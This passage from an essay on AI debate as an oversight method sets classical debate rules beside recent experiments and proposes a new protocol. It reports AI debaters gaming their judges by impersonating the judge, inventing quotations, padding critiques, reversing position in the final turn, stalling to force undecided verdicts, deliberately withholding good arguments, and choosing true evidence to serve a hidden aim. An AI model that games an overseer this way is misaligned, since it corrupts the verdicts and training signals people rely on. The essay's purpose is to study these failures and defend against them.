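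Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for a correct verdict. The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side that would otherwise win half its debates would win almost 59%. The estimated shifts for the separate manipulations were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

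The size of the overall effect is hard to interpret because Liu's team first screened the rewritten debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Jargon or padding that had not passed this test might have less effect on people. But a trained debater could make many more attempts, and could test them on the judge it had to convince.

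The design may also have exaggerated the effect. The opponent's turns were the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent never had a chance to expose a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. This removed the main protection that debate is supposed to offer. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, which judges may have been right to take into account. (Both points are inferences from the description of the method.)

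Only 30% of the judges could say, after giving their verdicts, which side had used the manipulation. Those judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but some may have suspected a side because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed for each story, so the two stories in which that debater spoke first may just have been easier.

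### Training against a judge that never changes

Liu's team told their debaters which manipulations to use, so the experiment cannot show whether debaters would discover them in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives better evidence on that question. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using it as both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train further. The proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The team had the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

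In a second set of runs, the proposer had no critic. Its rewards kept rising even after its accuracy had begun to fall. To see what was happening to the judge, the team calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct approvals and rejections, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong approvals and rejections. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

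Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of these and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.73. If the proposer learns to get 20 of the wrong solutions approved, the MCC falls to 0.19, although 75% of the verdicts are still right.

The judge's MCC fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers.

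The two-point gain is small, and Kenton's team admit that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because on questions without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

When the proposer trained without a critic, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

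Manipulation also seems to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, results on unseen problems worsened more with training on true answers than with training on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on almost any question, whereas each problem requires its own mathematics.

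Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions made the manipulation appear sooner. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and its accuracy later fell faster than it did without the steps.

### Critics that cheat

Adding a critic introduces a second debater who might manipulate the judge. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and eventually won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In the main runs, the team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer ones. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will normally produce judge hacking.

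Even with the limits, critics quibbled over the wording of problems and seldom conceded that a solution was right. The team's instructions made no lasting difference. Some critics had orders to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions, while others had orders to make the strongest case against every solution. All of them learned the same behaviour because they gained whatever the proposer lost. The Nyāya school's advice to enter contests only to defend knowledge would probably have as little effect if developers merely wrote it into an AI debater's instructions. (This comparison is an inference.)

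Rewards could also override bad instructions. When Kenton's team told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first. Later in training it solved the problems instead, presumably because that was an easier way to win.

The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed them.

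When the proposer could rebut the critique, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable than with a critique alone, and the proposer's accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge. The rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the normal judge, early runs showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

A program could stop some of these tricks without a wise judge. It could label each speaker's text so that nobody can pose as the judge, and it could check every quotation, as Khan and colleagues' debating tool did. Objections to ambiguous wording are harder to deal with because some of them are fair.

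### Why another team's judge failed

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report that their critics learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotive language without finding a real fault. In debates with four turns, a critic would agree with the proposer at first, then reverse its position in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

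The proposer's accuracy nevertheless rose, possibly because the training method compared each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions score higher on average, so the proposer can learn from the verdicts. But the same judge would be useless for deciding whether to accept a code change, since it would reject nine out of ten good changes.

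Kenton's team attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and models.

| | Kenton's team | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier problems that the debaters could mostly solve and judge already |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with each output capped at 768 tokens (word fragments) |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
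| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, perhaps 550 words |
| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

They point out that a model that can already solve the problems and judge the solutions has little left to learn about either. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened their debaters by limiting the length of their reasoning. A critic with little left to learn about finding faults would plausibly learn to be more persuasive instead, but neither team tested this.

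Wells and colleagues blame their protocol, in which the critic had no incentive to be honest and always had the last word. But the two-turn debates run by Kenton's team had both features, and their judge held up. Critique length may therefore have mattered more, especially since Kenton's critics also took over when they could write freely. The quality of the judge probably mattered too, since the same decline was slower and less extreme when Wells and colleagues used the debaters' own model as the judge.

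Wells and colleagues' result comes from one training run per set-up, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than those for the comparison without a critic. They suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that their objections are spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or only lead to subtler tricks. Elasky and colleagues' rule against changing position would at least have forbidden the sudden reversal.

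### Water-clocks and short answers

Athenian courts also limited speeches. Aristotle's *The Athenian Constitution* describes water-clocks that timed the litigants. In a private case involving more than 5,000 drachmas, each side had ten measures of water for its first speech and three for its second. In one involving less than 1,000, each side had five and two. A measure probably took about three minutes to run out, so the longest of these speeches lasted about half an hour. The litigants also swore to keep to the point.

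Both sides in an Athenian case had the same speaking time, but in the DeepMind experiments the word limit applied to critiques and rebuttals and not to the proposer's solution. Exempting the solution is reasonable if it needs more space than an objection, but it would be risky if the proposer had learned to impress the judge by writing at length.

The official in charge of the clock stopped the water while the clerk read out a law, an affidavit or a treaty. (According to Aristotle, he did not do this in cases timed by a set division of the day.) Speakers could therefore present documents without losing time for argument. Developers could similarly exclude from the word count any material that a program has verified, such as a genuine quotation or the output of a test. A critic with a failing input could then show it in full and still have 150 words to explain it. There would have to be some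 limit on this material too, since a debater could bury the judge in genuine but irrelevant quotations. (Nobody seems to have tried this rule in AI debate.)

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates complains that public speakers are like books, which can neither answer a question nor ask one. He says that if someone asks them even a small question, they go on like a bronze vessel that keeps ringing after it is struck. Later he claims to be forgetful and asks Protagoras to give shorter answers. Alcibiades, who is listening, says that Socrates is joking about his memory, but that a long speech will make most of the audience forget the question.

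Pettersson (2017), in *Dangerous Voices*, reads Socrates as worrying that long speeches deceive because they leave no room for questions and answers. On this reading, Socrates wanted short answers so that he could test each one before the conversation moved on. A word limit alone doesn't make room for that testing. In the two-turn debates run by Kenton's team, the critic made a short speech that nobody could answer. The proposer could reply only in the version with a rebuttal.

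The evidence on rebuttals is mixed. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge rates highest. On one set of programming problems, selection without a critic made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal as well raised accuracy further on the programming problems and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

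### What do word limits cost?

When Socrates asks for answers of the proper length, Protagoras asks who decides what length is proper. Developers of AI debate face the same question when they set word limits. A 150-word limit may leave enough room to point out an addition error but not to explain why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates showed that tight limits can make even honest debaters ambiguous.

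A strict word limit could also change which faults a critic reports. Suppose a solution has a subtle error that takes 300 words to explain and a clumsy sentence that takes 20 words to ridicule. A critic limited to 150 words may do better by attacking the sentence. If the judge learns to ignore such attacks, the real error still goes undetected. The DeepMind team acknowledge in their post that limiting the critic may suppress substantive objections and so let subtle flaws through.

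The limit did not apply to the critic's hidden reasoning, so the critic could search for faults at any length and show the judge only its conclusion. This can help an honest critic. Arcadia Alignment gave its critics no hidden reasoning, and they often announced and withdrew several faults before finding a real one, by which time the judge had little reason to trust them.

More space would not necessarily help an honest critic either. In a separate experiment, Kenton's team rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the proposer was right. The critic learned slowly, although one trained only to classify solutions became fairly good at that task. Kenton's team suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. If so, a critic could classify a solution correctly and still fail to convince the judge, with or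 without a word limit.

The DeepMind team's defence of their critics is that developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt, and they accept that it may lie if this makes the proposer more accurate. This is a reasonable defence as far as the proposer's accuracy is concerned. However, the proposer and the critic were the same model. In their post, the team warn that rewarding bad behaviour in training could make a model more willing to misbehave in general. By the same reasoning, a model that earns rewards for lying as a critic might become less honest as a proposer. (This objection is an inference, and the experiments did not measure honesty outside the debates.)

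It is also unclear how much training the critic needs, if any. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, selecting the most effective critiques barely changed the proposer's accuracy. If this held in real training, developers could use a critic that is never trained against the judge and so never learns to cheat. But in early runs by Kenton's team, debates with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. The two results are hard to compare because Arcadia Alignment only selected among existing critiques, while training can produce new kinds of critique.

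### Does impartiality help?

The Nyāya rules required a judge to be free from passion and hatred. Such a judge will not favour a friend but may still be impressed by length, confidence or technical language. Either side can exploit these preferences, so a judge who treats both debaters alike can still be easy to mislead. Manipulation swayed the participants in the detective study, though they had no stake in which suspect was guilty, and the frozen judge in the DeepMind experiments, though it gained nothing from any verdict.

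More effort does not necessarily help a judge notice an error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers answers that GPT-4 had written to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers researched the questions online and became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. Half also had guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up, but this gave them no overall advantage. No debater argued against the answers, so the result does not show that debate would fail in the same way.

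A checklist might help by directing the judge's attention. In the detective study, judges whose explanations concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who explained their verdicts. However, the judges who noticed the physical evidence may have been better at solving cases anyway. Liu's team suggest asking judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but they haven't tested this. The DeepMind team suggest adding rules to the judge's instructions, and a list of faults like the Nyāya grounds of defeat could supply some of them.

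A separate model could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style before the judge reads them. This would remove emotive language and words in capitals, but it wouldn't correct a misleading choice of facts, and the rewriter might drop an important qualification. Developers could also draw a different judge at random for each debate, much as Athens chose the official at the water-clock by lot. Debaters could then no longer specialise in one judge's weaknesses, but they could still exploit any that all the judges share.

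UK AISI proposes letting one debater overrule a small share of the judge's answers and leaves developers to choose the share. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal is to raise the share until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This would protect the judge as much as the task allows, though that might still not be enough.

Developers can at least detect when a judge begins to fail. Wells and colleagues note that periodic tests on questions with known answers would reveal the decline, even if most training questions have no known answer. The tests have to continue throughout training, because the judge may fail only after the debaters have learned its weaknesses. They also have to resemble the questions being debated, since debaters might learn to mislead a judge about experimental design while its verdicts on mathematics stay reliable.

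## Who should end the debate, and what should the verdict say?

Tests on known answers can show whether a judge is reliable, but not when it should give a verdict or what the verdict should contain. Most AI debate experiments end the debate after a fixed number of turns and make the judge choose a winner. This makes the results easy to compare, but the last turn may come just before a decisive reply, and even a judge who has learnt nothing has to choose. Letting the judge decide when to stop isn't obviously better, since about a third of the errors that Michael and colleagues examined happened because the judge stopped too early.

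### How classical debates ended

Munāẓara had no fixed length. It ended when the claimant could no longer support the thesis and fell silent, or when the proof reached premises that the questioner had to accept. The manuals argued that one of these endings was inevitable, because nobody can produce new proofs and objections for ever. Mugtama's *The Art of Debate in the Qur'an*, a magazine article, adds that the loser concedes because the truth has become clear. If the parties only want to silence each other, the exchange is a mere disputation (*mujādala*).

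The argument from exhaustion is weaker for AI systems. They can produce another objection in seconds at almost no cost, so a debate without a limit might continue until the developers ran out of money.

In the *obligationes*, the opponent ended the exercise by saying "Cedat tempus". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, this could mean "Time is up!" or "Time out!", a pause for the opponent to point out a mistake. William of Ockham, quoted by Uckelman, let the opponent call time whenever he pleased. But the opponent lost if the respondent stayed consistent for the agreed period, according to Dutilh Novaes (2005) in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*.

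The protocol that Holland and colleagues analysed has a similar ending. One debater works through a long computation, and the other can stop it at any step. The judge then checks only that step, and the debater who stopped the computation loses if the step was accurate enough. If nobody stops it, the result of the last step decides the debate. The challenger therefore chooses the moment but pays for choosing badly. (The comparison with the *obligationes* is an inference.)

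The Nyāya school described a truth-seeking debate as ending in a state of knowledge called *nirṇaya*, or ascertainment. The *Nyāya-sūtra* defines it as settling a matter, after doubt, by considering a thesis and its opposite. An AI judge could imitate this by stopping once its confidence passed a threshold such as 0.9. But its confidence may rise and fall during a debate, so a debater whose striking point pushed it past the threshold would win before the other side could answer. The judge should hear at least one reply before stopping.

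In scholastic disputations, the master usually gave his decision, called a determination, on a different day from the argument. In the first session, which lasted several hours, a junior scholar answered arguments from the audience while a secretary took notes. The master therefore had time to think and a record to work from.

### A determination by Aquinas

Thomas Aquinas wrote the *Summa theologiae* in the thirteenth century as a textbook, but he arranged its articles like disputations. In one article (II-II, question 77, article 3), he asks whether a seller must tell the buyer about defects in the goods.

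1. **Objections.** Aquinas gives four arguments that the seller need not do so. According to one, the seller forces nobody to buy, so judging the goods is the buyer's business. Another concerns a merchant who brings grain to a town where it is scarce and knows that other merchants are on their way. He may keep quiet about them, although the buyers would pay less if they knew, so it seems that sellers may keep quiet about defects too.
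2. **On the other hand** (*sed contra*). Aquinas cites an authority for the opposite view, St Ambrose, who held that sellers must disclose defects.
3. **Answer** (*respondeo*). A seller must disclose a hidden defect that could cause the buyer danger or loss. He need not mention an obvious one, such as a horse's missing eye, if he has lowered the price to allow for it.
4. **Replies.** Aquinas answers each objection in turn. Nobody can judge what they cannot see, so a seller who hides a defect has not really left the judgment to the buyer. The grain is a different case, because it is worth its price today and will only lose value later.

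Aquinas's main answer, that the seller must disclose defects, doesn't settle the grain case on its own. His reply to that objection shows where the rule stops.

### Should an AI judge answer every objection?

In an AI debate, the judge could do the same for every live objection, meaning one that the critic has neither withdrawn nor seen the proposer concede. Suppose the critic of a code change has two left. It says that the software runs on the wrong version of a library, and that one function crashes when it receives an empty file. The judge approves the change and gives these reasons:

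- The judge looked up the installed version of the library, and it is the right one.
- The proposer says that empty files never reach the function. The judge has not checked this.

These reasons show that the approval depends on an unchecked statement by the proposer, which a verdict of "approved" alone would not show.

The comparison with the scholastic master fails because he was expected to know more than the disputants, while the AI judge knows less than the debaters. The master could settle an objection by drawing a distinction that neither side had thought of. An AI judge that has to answer an objection it doesn't understand may invent an answer, as one did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A long verdict that answers every objection could then look more trustworthy than a short one without being more reliable.

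A weak judge should therefore report how each objection was answered, rather than supply missing answers itself. It could mark each objection as "checked", "answered but not checked" or "unanswered". This adaptation is an inference. The critic would also need a limit, such as three live objections at the end of the debate, or it could leave the judge with too many replies to write.

### A verdict of "not decided"

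If a serious objection remains unanswered, the accurate verdict may be "not decided". The burden of proof still determines whether the code change is accepted, but the record should distinguish a change that the judge found faulty from one left undecided. Otherwise, developers who later trained another model on the rejected changes as examples of bad code would teach it that some good code is bad.

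The *obligationes* show how to keep a judge from using such a verdict to avoid a hard decision. A respondent could grant a statement, deny it or answer "I doubt it". Under Burley's rules, the last answer was correct only if the earlier answers didn't settle the statement and the respondent didn't know whether it was true. Similarly, an AI judge could be required to name the objection that prevents a decision and explain how it would change the result.

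Debaters may also try to force an undecided verdict. Buhl and colleagues point out that in older forms of debate, a dishonest debater can force a draw by using an obfuscated argument. Whether the debater benefits depends on the reward for a draw.

Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0. A debater who is wrong wins 20% of the time if it argues until the judge can decide, so arguing earns it 0.2 on average. If it stalls, by changing the subject or adding claims that nobody has time to check, 90% of debates end undecided and it loses the rest. If an undecided debate earns d, stalling earns 0.9d. Stalling therefore pays when

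0.9d > 0.2, or d > 0.22.

| Reward when the debate is undecided | What a wrong proposer earns by stalling | What a wrong critic earns by stalling | Who prefers to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each side | 0.45 | 0.45 | Both |
| 0 for the proposer, 1 for the critic | 0 | 0.9 | The critic |
| 0.1 for each side | 0.09 | 0.09 | Neither |

The middle row applies the burden of proof to the rewards as well as to the code change. This removes the proposer's motive to stall but gives the critic a very strong motive to do so. Developers can avoid this by rejecting an undecided change while giving both debaters a small reward.

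This has drawbacks too. An honest debater gets little reward when the question is too hard, and the rewards no longer add up to a constant, which the 2018 theory assumes they do. If each debater has an even chance of winning, each also expects 0.5 from a decision and only 0.1 from an undecided debate, so both may encourage the judge to decide on poor evidence.

The respondent in the *obligationes* had an even better reason to delay, since he won when the time ran out. But he could only grant, deny or doubt each statement (some authors also let him distinguish its meanings), which left little room for stalling. Short prescribed answers might protect against stalling better than any way of setting the rewards.

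### Ending by agreement

A debate could also end when the debaters agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), using a method based on mediation between people. Two strong models, called consultants, first answer a difficult multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, they exchange arguments as follows.

1. Each reads the other's latest argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
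2. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and gives its reasons.
4. They stop if they agree, and otherwise continue for up to five turns.

A weaker model then reads the exchange and chooses an answer. In the debates used for comparison, the consultants had to defend their first answers for five turns. In another comparison, called "double consultancy", the judge saw arguments from two consultants who never replied to each other.

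Jiang's team used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions, and in each case exactly one consultant was right at first. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy averaged 19.6% without help. It rose to 62.1% with disagreement resolution, 57.0% with double consultancy and 49.2% with debate. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and eight of those differences were statistically significant.

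The last column below gives the score of a judge who always chose the stronger consultant's first answer.

| Consultants | Debate | Double consultancy | Disagreement resolution | Stronger consultant's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

On the hardest questions, from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the judges scored only about 38% after the consultants, GPT-4o and Claude, had tried to agree. Tossing a coin between the consultants' first answers would have given 50%.

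Developers may not know in advance which consultant is stronger, so Jiang's team also ran a test in which each was right about half the time. In that test, disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Its advantage seems real, at least with these models, although debate performed unusually badly here, no better than chance.

The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose their answer 605 times out of 607, so the consultants in effect decided the verdict. Based on the published accuracy figures, about 40% of the agreements between GPT-4o and Claude were wrong, as were about 30% of those between GLM-4.6 and Kimi.

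The consultants' confidence was a poor guide to which agreements were right. Jiang's team scored the models' stated confidence by its squared difference from the outcome, which counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores imply that the models stated a confidence of about 0.7 on average, whether their answers were right or wrong.

Jiang's team also offer a proof that agreement works better than debate when the judge is very weak and the consultants' confidence is accurate. It guarantees that both consultants are right with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared difference. But "high" confidence counted as 0.75 in the experiment, so β could never be lower than (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The guaranteed probability is then at most 1 − 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

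These experiments also assumed that the consultants would follow instructions and reason in good faith. Jiang's team acknowledge that dishonest models would be a problem for both methods, and they didn't train any models with their own method. If training rewarded agreement, two systems could learn to agree quickly on whatever answer was easiest to defend, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini would accept it.

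A concession in munāẓara was better evidence because the person who conceded lost something. AI debaters could face a similar choice if conceding earned 0.1 and losing by verdict earned 0. A debater would then gain by conceding only if it expected to win less than 10% of the time. In the stalling example, conceding would also be slightly better than stalling, which earns 0.09. But the judge should still check a code change after the critic concedes, because a critic can miss a fault that the proposer has missed too. (This proposal is an inference.)

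### From winning debates to honest answers

However the debate ends, a verdict for the proposer shows only that its case survived one opponent before one judge. Buhl and colleagues set out what else developers would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. They call the agent honest if its answers are correct. Their argument depends on four claims.

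1. **Training has taught the systems to debate well.** Neither system could do noticeably better by changing how it debates.
2. **Good debating produces correct answers.** When both systems debate this well, they give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. **The system stays honest in use.** Developers keep holding debates about its actions and retraining it on the results, so its error rate doesn't rise much.
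4. **The remaining errors are tolerable.** The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few of them.

The first claim can be false even if the systems win and their scores have stopped improving. A debater might be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain good arguments so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never mention one kind of security flaw. Buhl and colleagues suggest continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not avoiding good arguments. But they admit that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

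Developers can't support the second claim by comparing the answers with the truth, because they don't know the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that explores every possible argument and reply and asks a judge about each line. Developers would have to show that a debate along a single line usually gives the same result as this process, and that the process usually finds the truth.

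The process could fail if an expert's judgment comes from long experience and the expert cannot put it into an argument. It could also fail if a debater uses a word in different senses in different lines of argument, since no judge sees the whole debate. The classical master had an advantage here because he could review the entire disputation before deciding.

The third and fourth claims are about use, so no number of victories in training can establish them. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and at most 1% of them are bad, which allows about ten bad actions. If sabotage would take 50, the company is probably safe, but if it would take five, it isn't. If one action could cause a disaster, even a very low error rate is too high, and retraining would come too late.

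Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check for the finished paper, in which the company holds several debates and uses the paper only if it passes every one. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, its chance of passing three would be 0.2³ = 0.8%. But if all three judges shared the same blind spot, the second and third debates would add almost no protection.

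They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. A winning record in debates is evidence for part of that argument but doesn't show that a system is safe to use.

### Honest arguments with another purpose

Even a system that always gives correct answers may use a debate for some other purpose. Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task, such as winning, from any hidden aim the debater pursues at the same time. If several honest arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that also serves its hidden aim.

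In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, but a debater wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is right, and every statement may be true, but the judge now holds a belief about the cause that nobody has tested.

The same could happen with code. Suppose two teams have each written 20 faulty files, and developers ask a critic for one fault in each of 30 debates. If the critic takes 20 of its examples from the first team and ten from the second, every fault is real, yet readers will probably conclude that the first team does worse work. (This adapts a simpler search problem that Holland and colleagues use.)

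Holland and colleagues prove that this kind of influence is possible in a mathematical model of debate, but they do not show that current AI systems attempt it. Their result still means that developers can't judge a debate by the accuracy of its verdict alone, especially if people will read the transcript afterwards.

The verdict's wording can help a little. The verdict could answer only the question asked and list anything else the debaters raised as untested, such as "the cause of the damage was not examined". This would warn later readers, though the judge may already have formed an opinion on those points. Holland and colleagues mention restricting access to transcripts and shortening debates, but both would need separate study because they could make verdicts less accurate.

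Both measures also conflict with the scholastic practice of answering every objection. The judge has to repeat an objection to answer it, so a full determination passes on more of the debaters' chosen material than a one-word verdict does. Developers who want reasons that others can check will have to accept some of this risk.

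## How could the rules be combined in one protocol and tested?

Classical debaters followed their rules as a set, and a rule that helps by itself may not help when combined with others. A project at Ibn Haldun University in Istanbul has turned the rules of munāẓara into a complete debate format, though for students rather than AI systems.

### A munāẓara format for students

The ADAB project, named after the Arabic word for good manners, offers a debate format called the Munāẓara Engagement Model as an alternative to competitive university debating. In *Towards a Munāẓara-Inspired Ethical Argumentation and Debate Model*, Sadek, Oruç and colleagues call classical munāẓara overly cooperative and modern debating overly adversarial, and they aim for a balance between the two.

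A proponent defends a motion, an opponent questions it, and a judge oversees them. The organisers assign the roles regardless of what the debaters believe and reveal the motion 15 minutes in advance. The debate has three stages.

1. **Opening (up to 10 minutes).** The proponent defines the terms, and the opponent asks for clarification or suggests corrections. The two then confer for three minutes and jointly state what they will debate.
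2. **Argument (up to 20 minutes).** The proponent gives an argument for the motion. The opponent tests it with the three classical munāẓara moves. No move may last longer than a minute.
3. **Conclusion (4 minutes).** Each debater has two minutes to assess the debate, without adding arguments. They may admit defeat or say that they have changed their minds.

The judge assesses all three stages, but the format has no settled scoring method. Sadek and colleagues would like to penalise bad conduct but leave the details to future tests with experienced debaters as judges.

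No trial results seem to have appeared. The John Templeton Foundation's *Adab in Dialogue* describes the pilot grant and lists a protocol and a simple online interface as planned outputs, but no trial. Ibn Haldun University's *ADAB in Dialogue* doesn't list a trial among the outputs either. The university's *Reflections on Dr Young's Answers* mentions plans for clubs, coaching and tournaments called "Meets".

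Ibn Haldun University's *Preliminary Munazara Engagement Model* has the proponent define the terms. The published rules still contain an editor's query about what happens if she takes nine minutes to do it. Students would probably settle this with common sense, but an AI system trained to win might learn to use up the time.

The opening stage could still be useful for AI debate, because the debaters agree on the wording before either is losing. Another munāẓara rule, the one against hastiness, is less suitable. *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* (Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek, 2023) lists hastiness among a challenger's faults and defines it as arguing against a claim before asking for the argument that supports it. An AI critic that has found a failing input should present it immediately, since a weak judge can test it.

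### Language models that follow classical rules

Two recent systems apply classical rules to language models, but neither tests whether the rules help a weaker judge.

In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) trained language models to reason in six steps taken from the Nyāya school. The steps are to state what is in doubt, name the sources of knowledge, build a five-part argument, test the conclusion by supposing the opposite, look for fallacies, and state whether the reasoning has reached certainty. Sathish trained the larger model, which has eight billion parameters, on 55 worked logic problems.

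The trained model answered all ten test problems correctly in one evaluation. In another, it scored 40%, the same as before training. Only four of its ten answers in the main evaluation followed the six-step format properly, and a common failure in the project was leaving out the search for fallacies. Ten problems are too few to show whether the method works, since one answer changes the score by ten points. The evaluations also didn't test debate, because the model had no opponent.

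*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a dialogue between a human expert and a language model that resembles the medieval *obligationes*. The expert begins with a statement called the *positum*, as in the medieval exercise. The model then looks for conflicts among the statements the expert has asserted and denied. The expert can withdraw a statement, refine it, or reject the alleged conflict. The system records each conflict the expert accepts, so readers can trace every rule in the resulting knowledge base to a point in the dialogue.

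Allen tried this in a single session on PROV-O, a web standard for describing where data come from. The conflicts matched design decisions that the standard's developers had documented. But the person in this dialogue is the expert and has the final say, whereas the judge in AI debate knows less than the debaters. Allen can treat a false alarm from the model as one wasted turn because the expert will dismiss it, but a weak judge might believe it.

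No published language-model system seems to use the rules of munāẓara or scholastic disputation. Some ordinary debate systems have similar rules, although the comparison is an inference. In *iMAD* (2025), the opposing debater may explicitly agree, and the judge must give a reason after each round. Prasad and Nguyen told their debaters to quote every point of disagreement and warned them that shifting their arguments would damage their credibility. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic puzzles about knights, knaves and spies, differed from the classical rules in its treatment of uncertainty, since its instructions forbade the answer "unknown".

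### A candidate protocol

The following protocol is inferred from the classical rules and the experiments on AI debate. No published work proposes it, and nobody has tested it.

1. The proposer submits a code change and a short claim about what it does. The critic may ask what the terms mean. The agreed wording goes on record, and neither side may alter it.
2. The critic studies the change and either agrees with the claim or raises up to three numbered objections of at most 150 words each. If it agrees, the judge runs the project's tests and goes to step 7.
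3. Each objection must, if sound, count against the recorded claim. The critic can show a failure, for example with a particular input, or demand proof of one premise. A demand for proof must include some evidence for the doubt.
4. The proposer answers each objection by number. The critic may reply once to each answer but may not add objections. It may also question a copy of the proposer saved after step 1 and quote what the copy says.
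5. A program looks for five faults: a changed claim, a contradiction between two quoted statements, an objection without an answer, a false quotation, and a test result that it can't reproduce. The judge confirms any doubtful case. A debater may correct a fault once. If it refuses, it loses its reward, but the other debater gains nothing and the judge still has to decide about the code.
6. The judge marks each objection as "confirmed", "answered and checked", "answered but not checked" or "unanswered", and states what it checked.
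7. The verdict is "faulty" if the judge has confirmed an objection. It is "accepted" if the judge has checked a satisfactory answer to every objection or, where the critic agreed, if the tests pass. Otherwise it is "not decided". Developers use only accepted changes.

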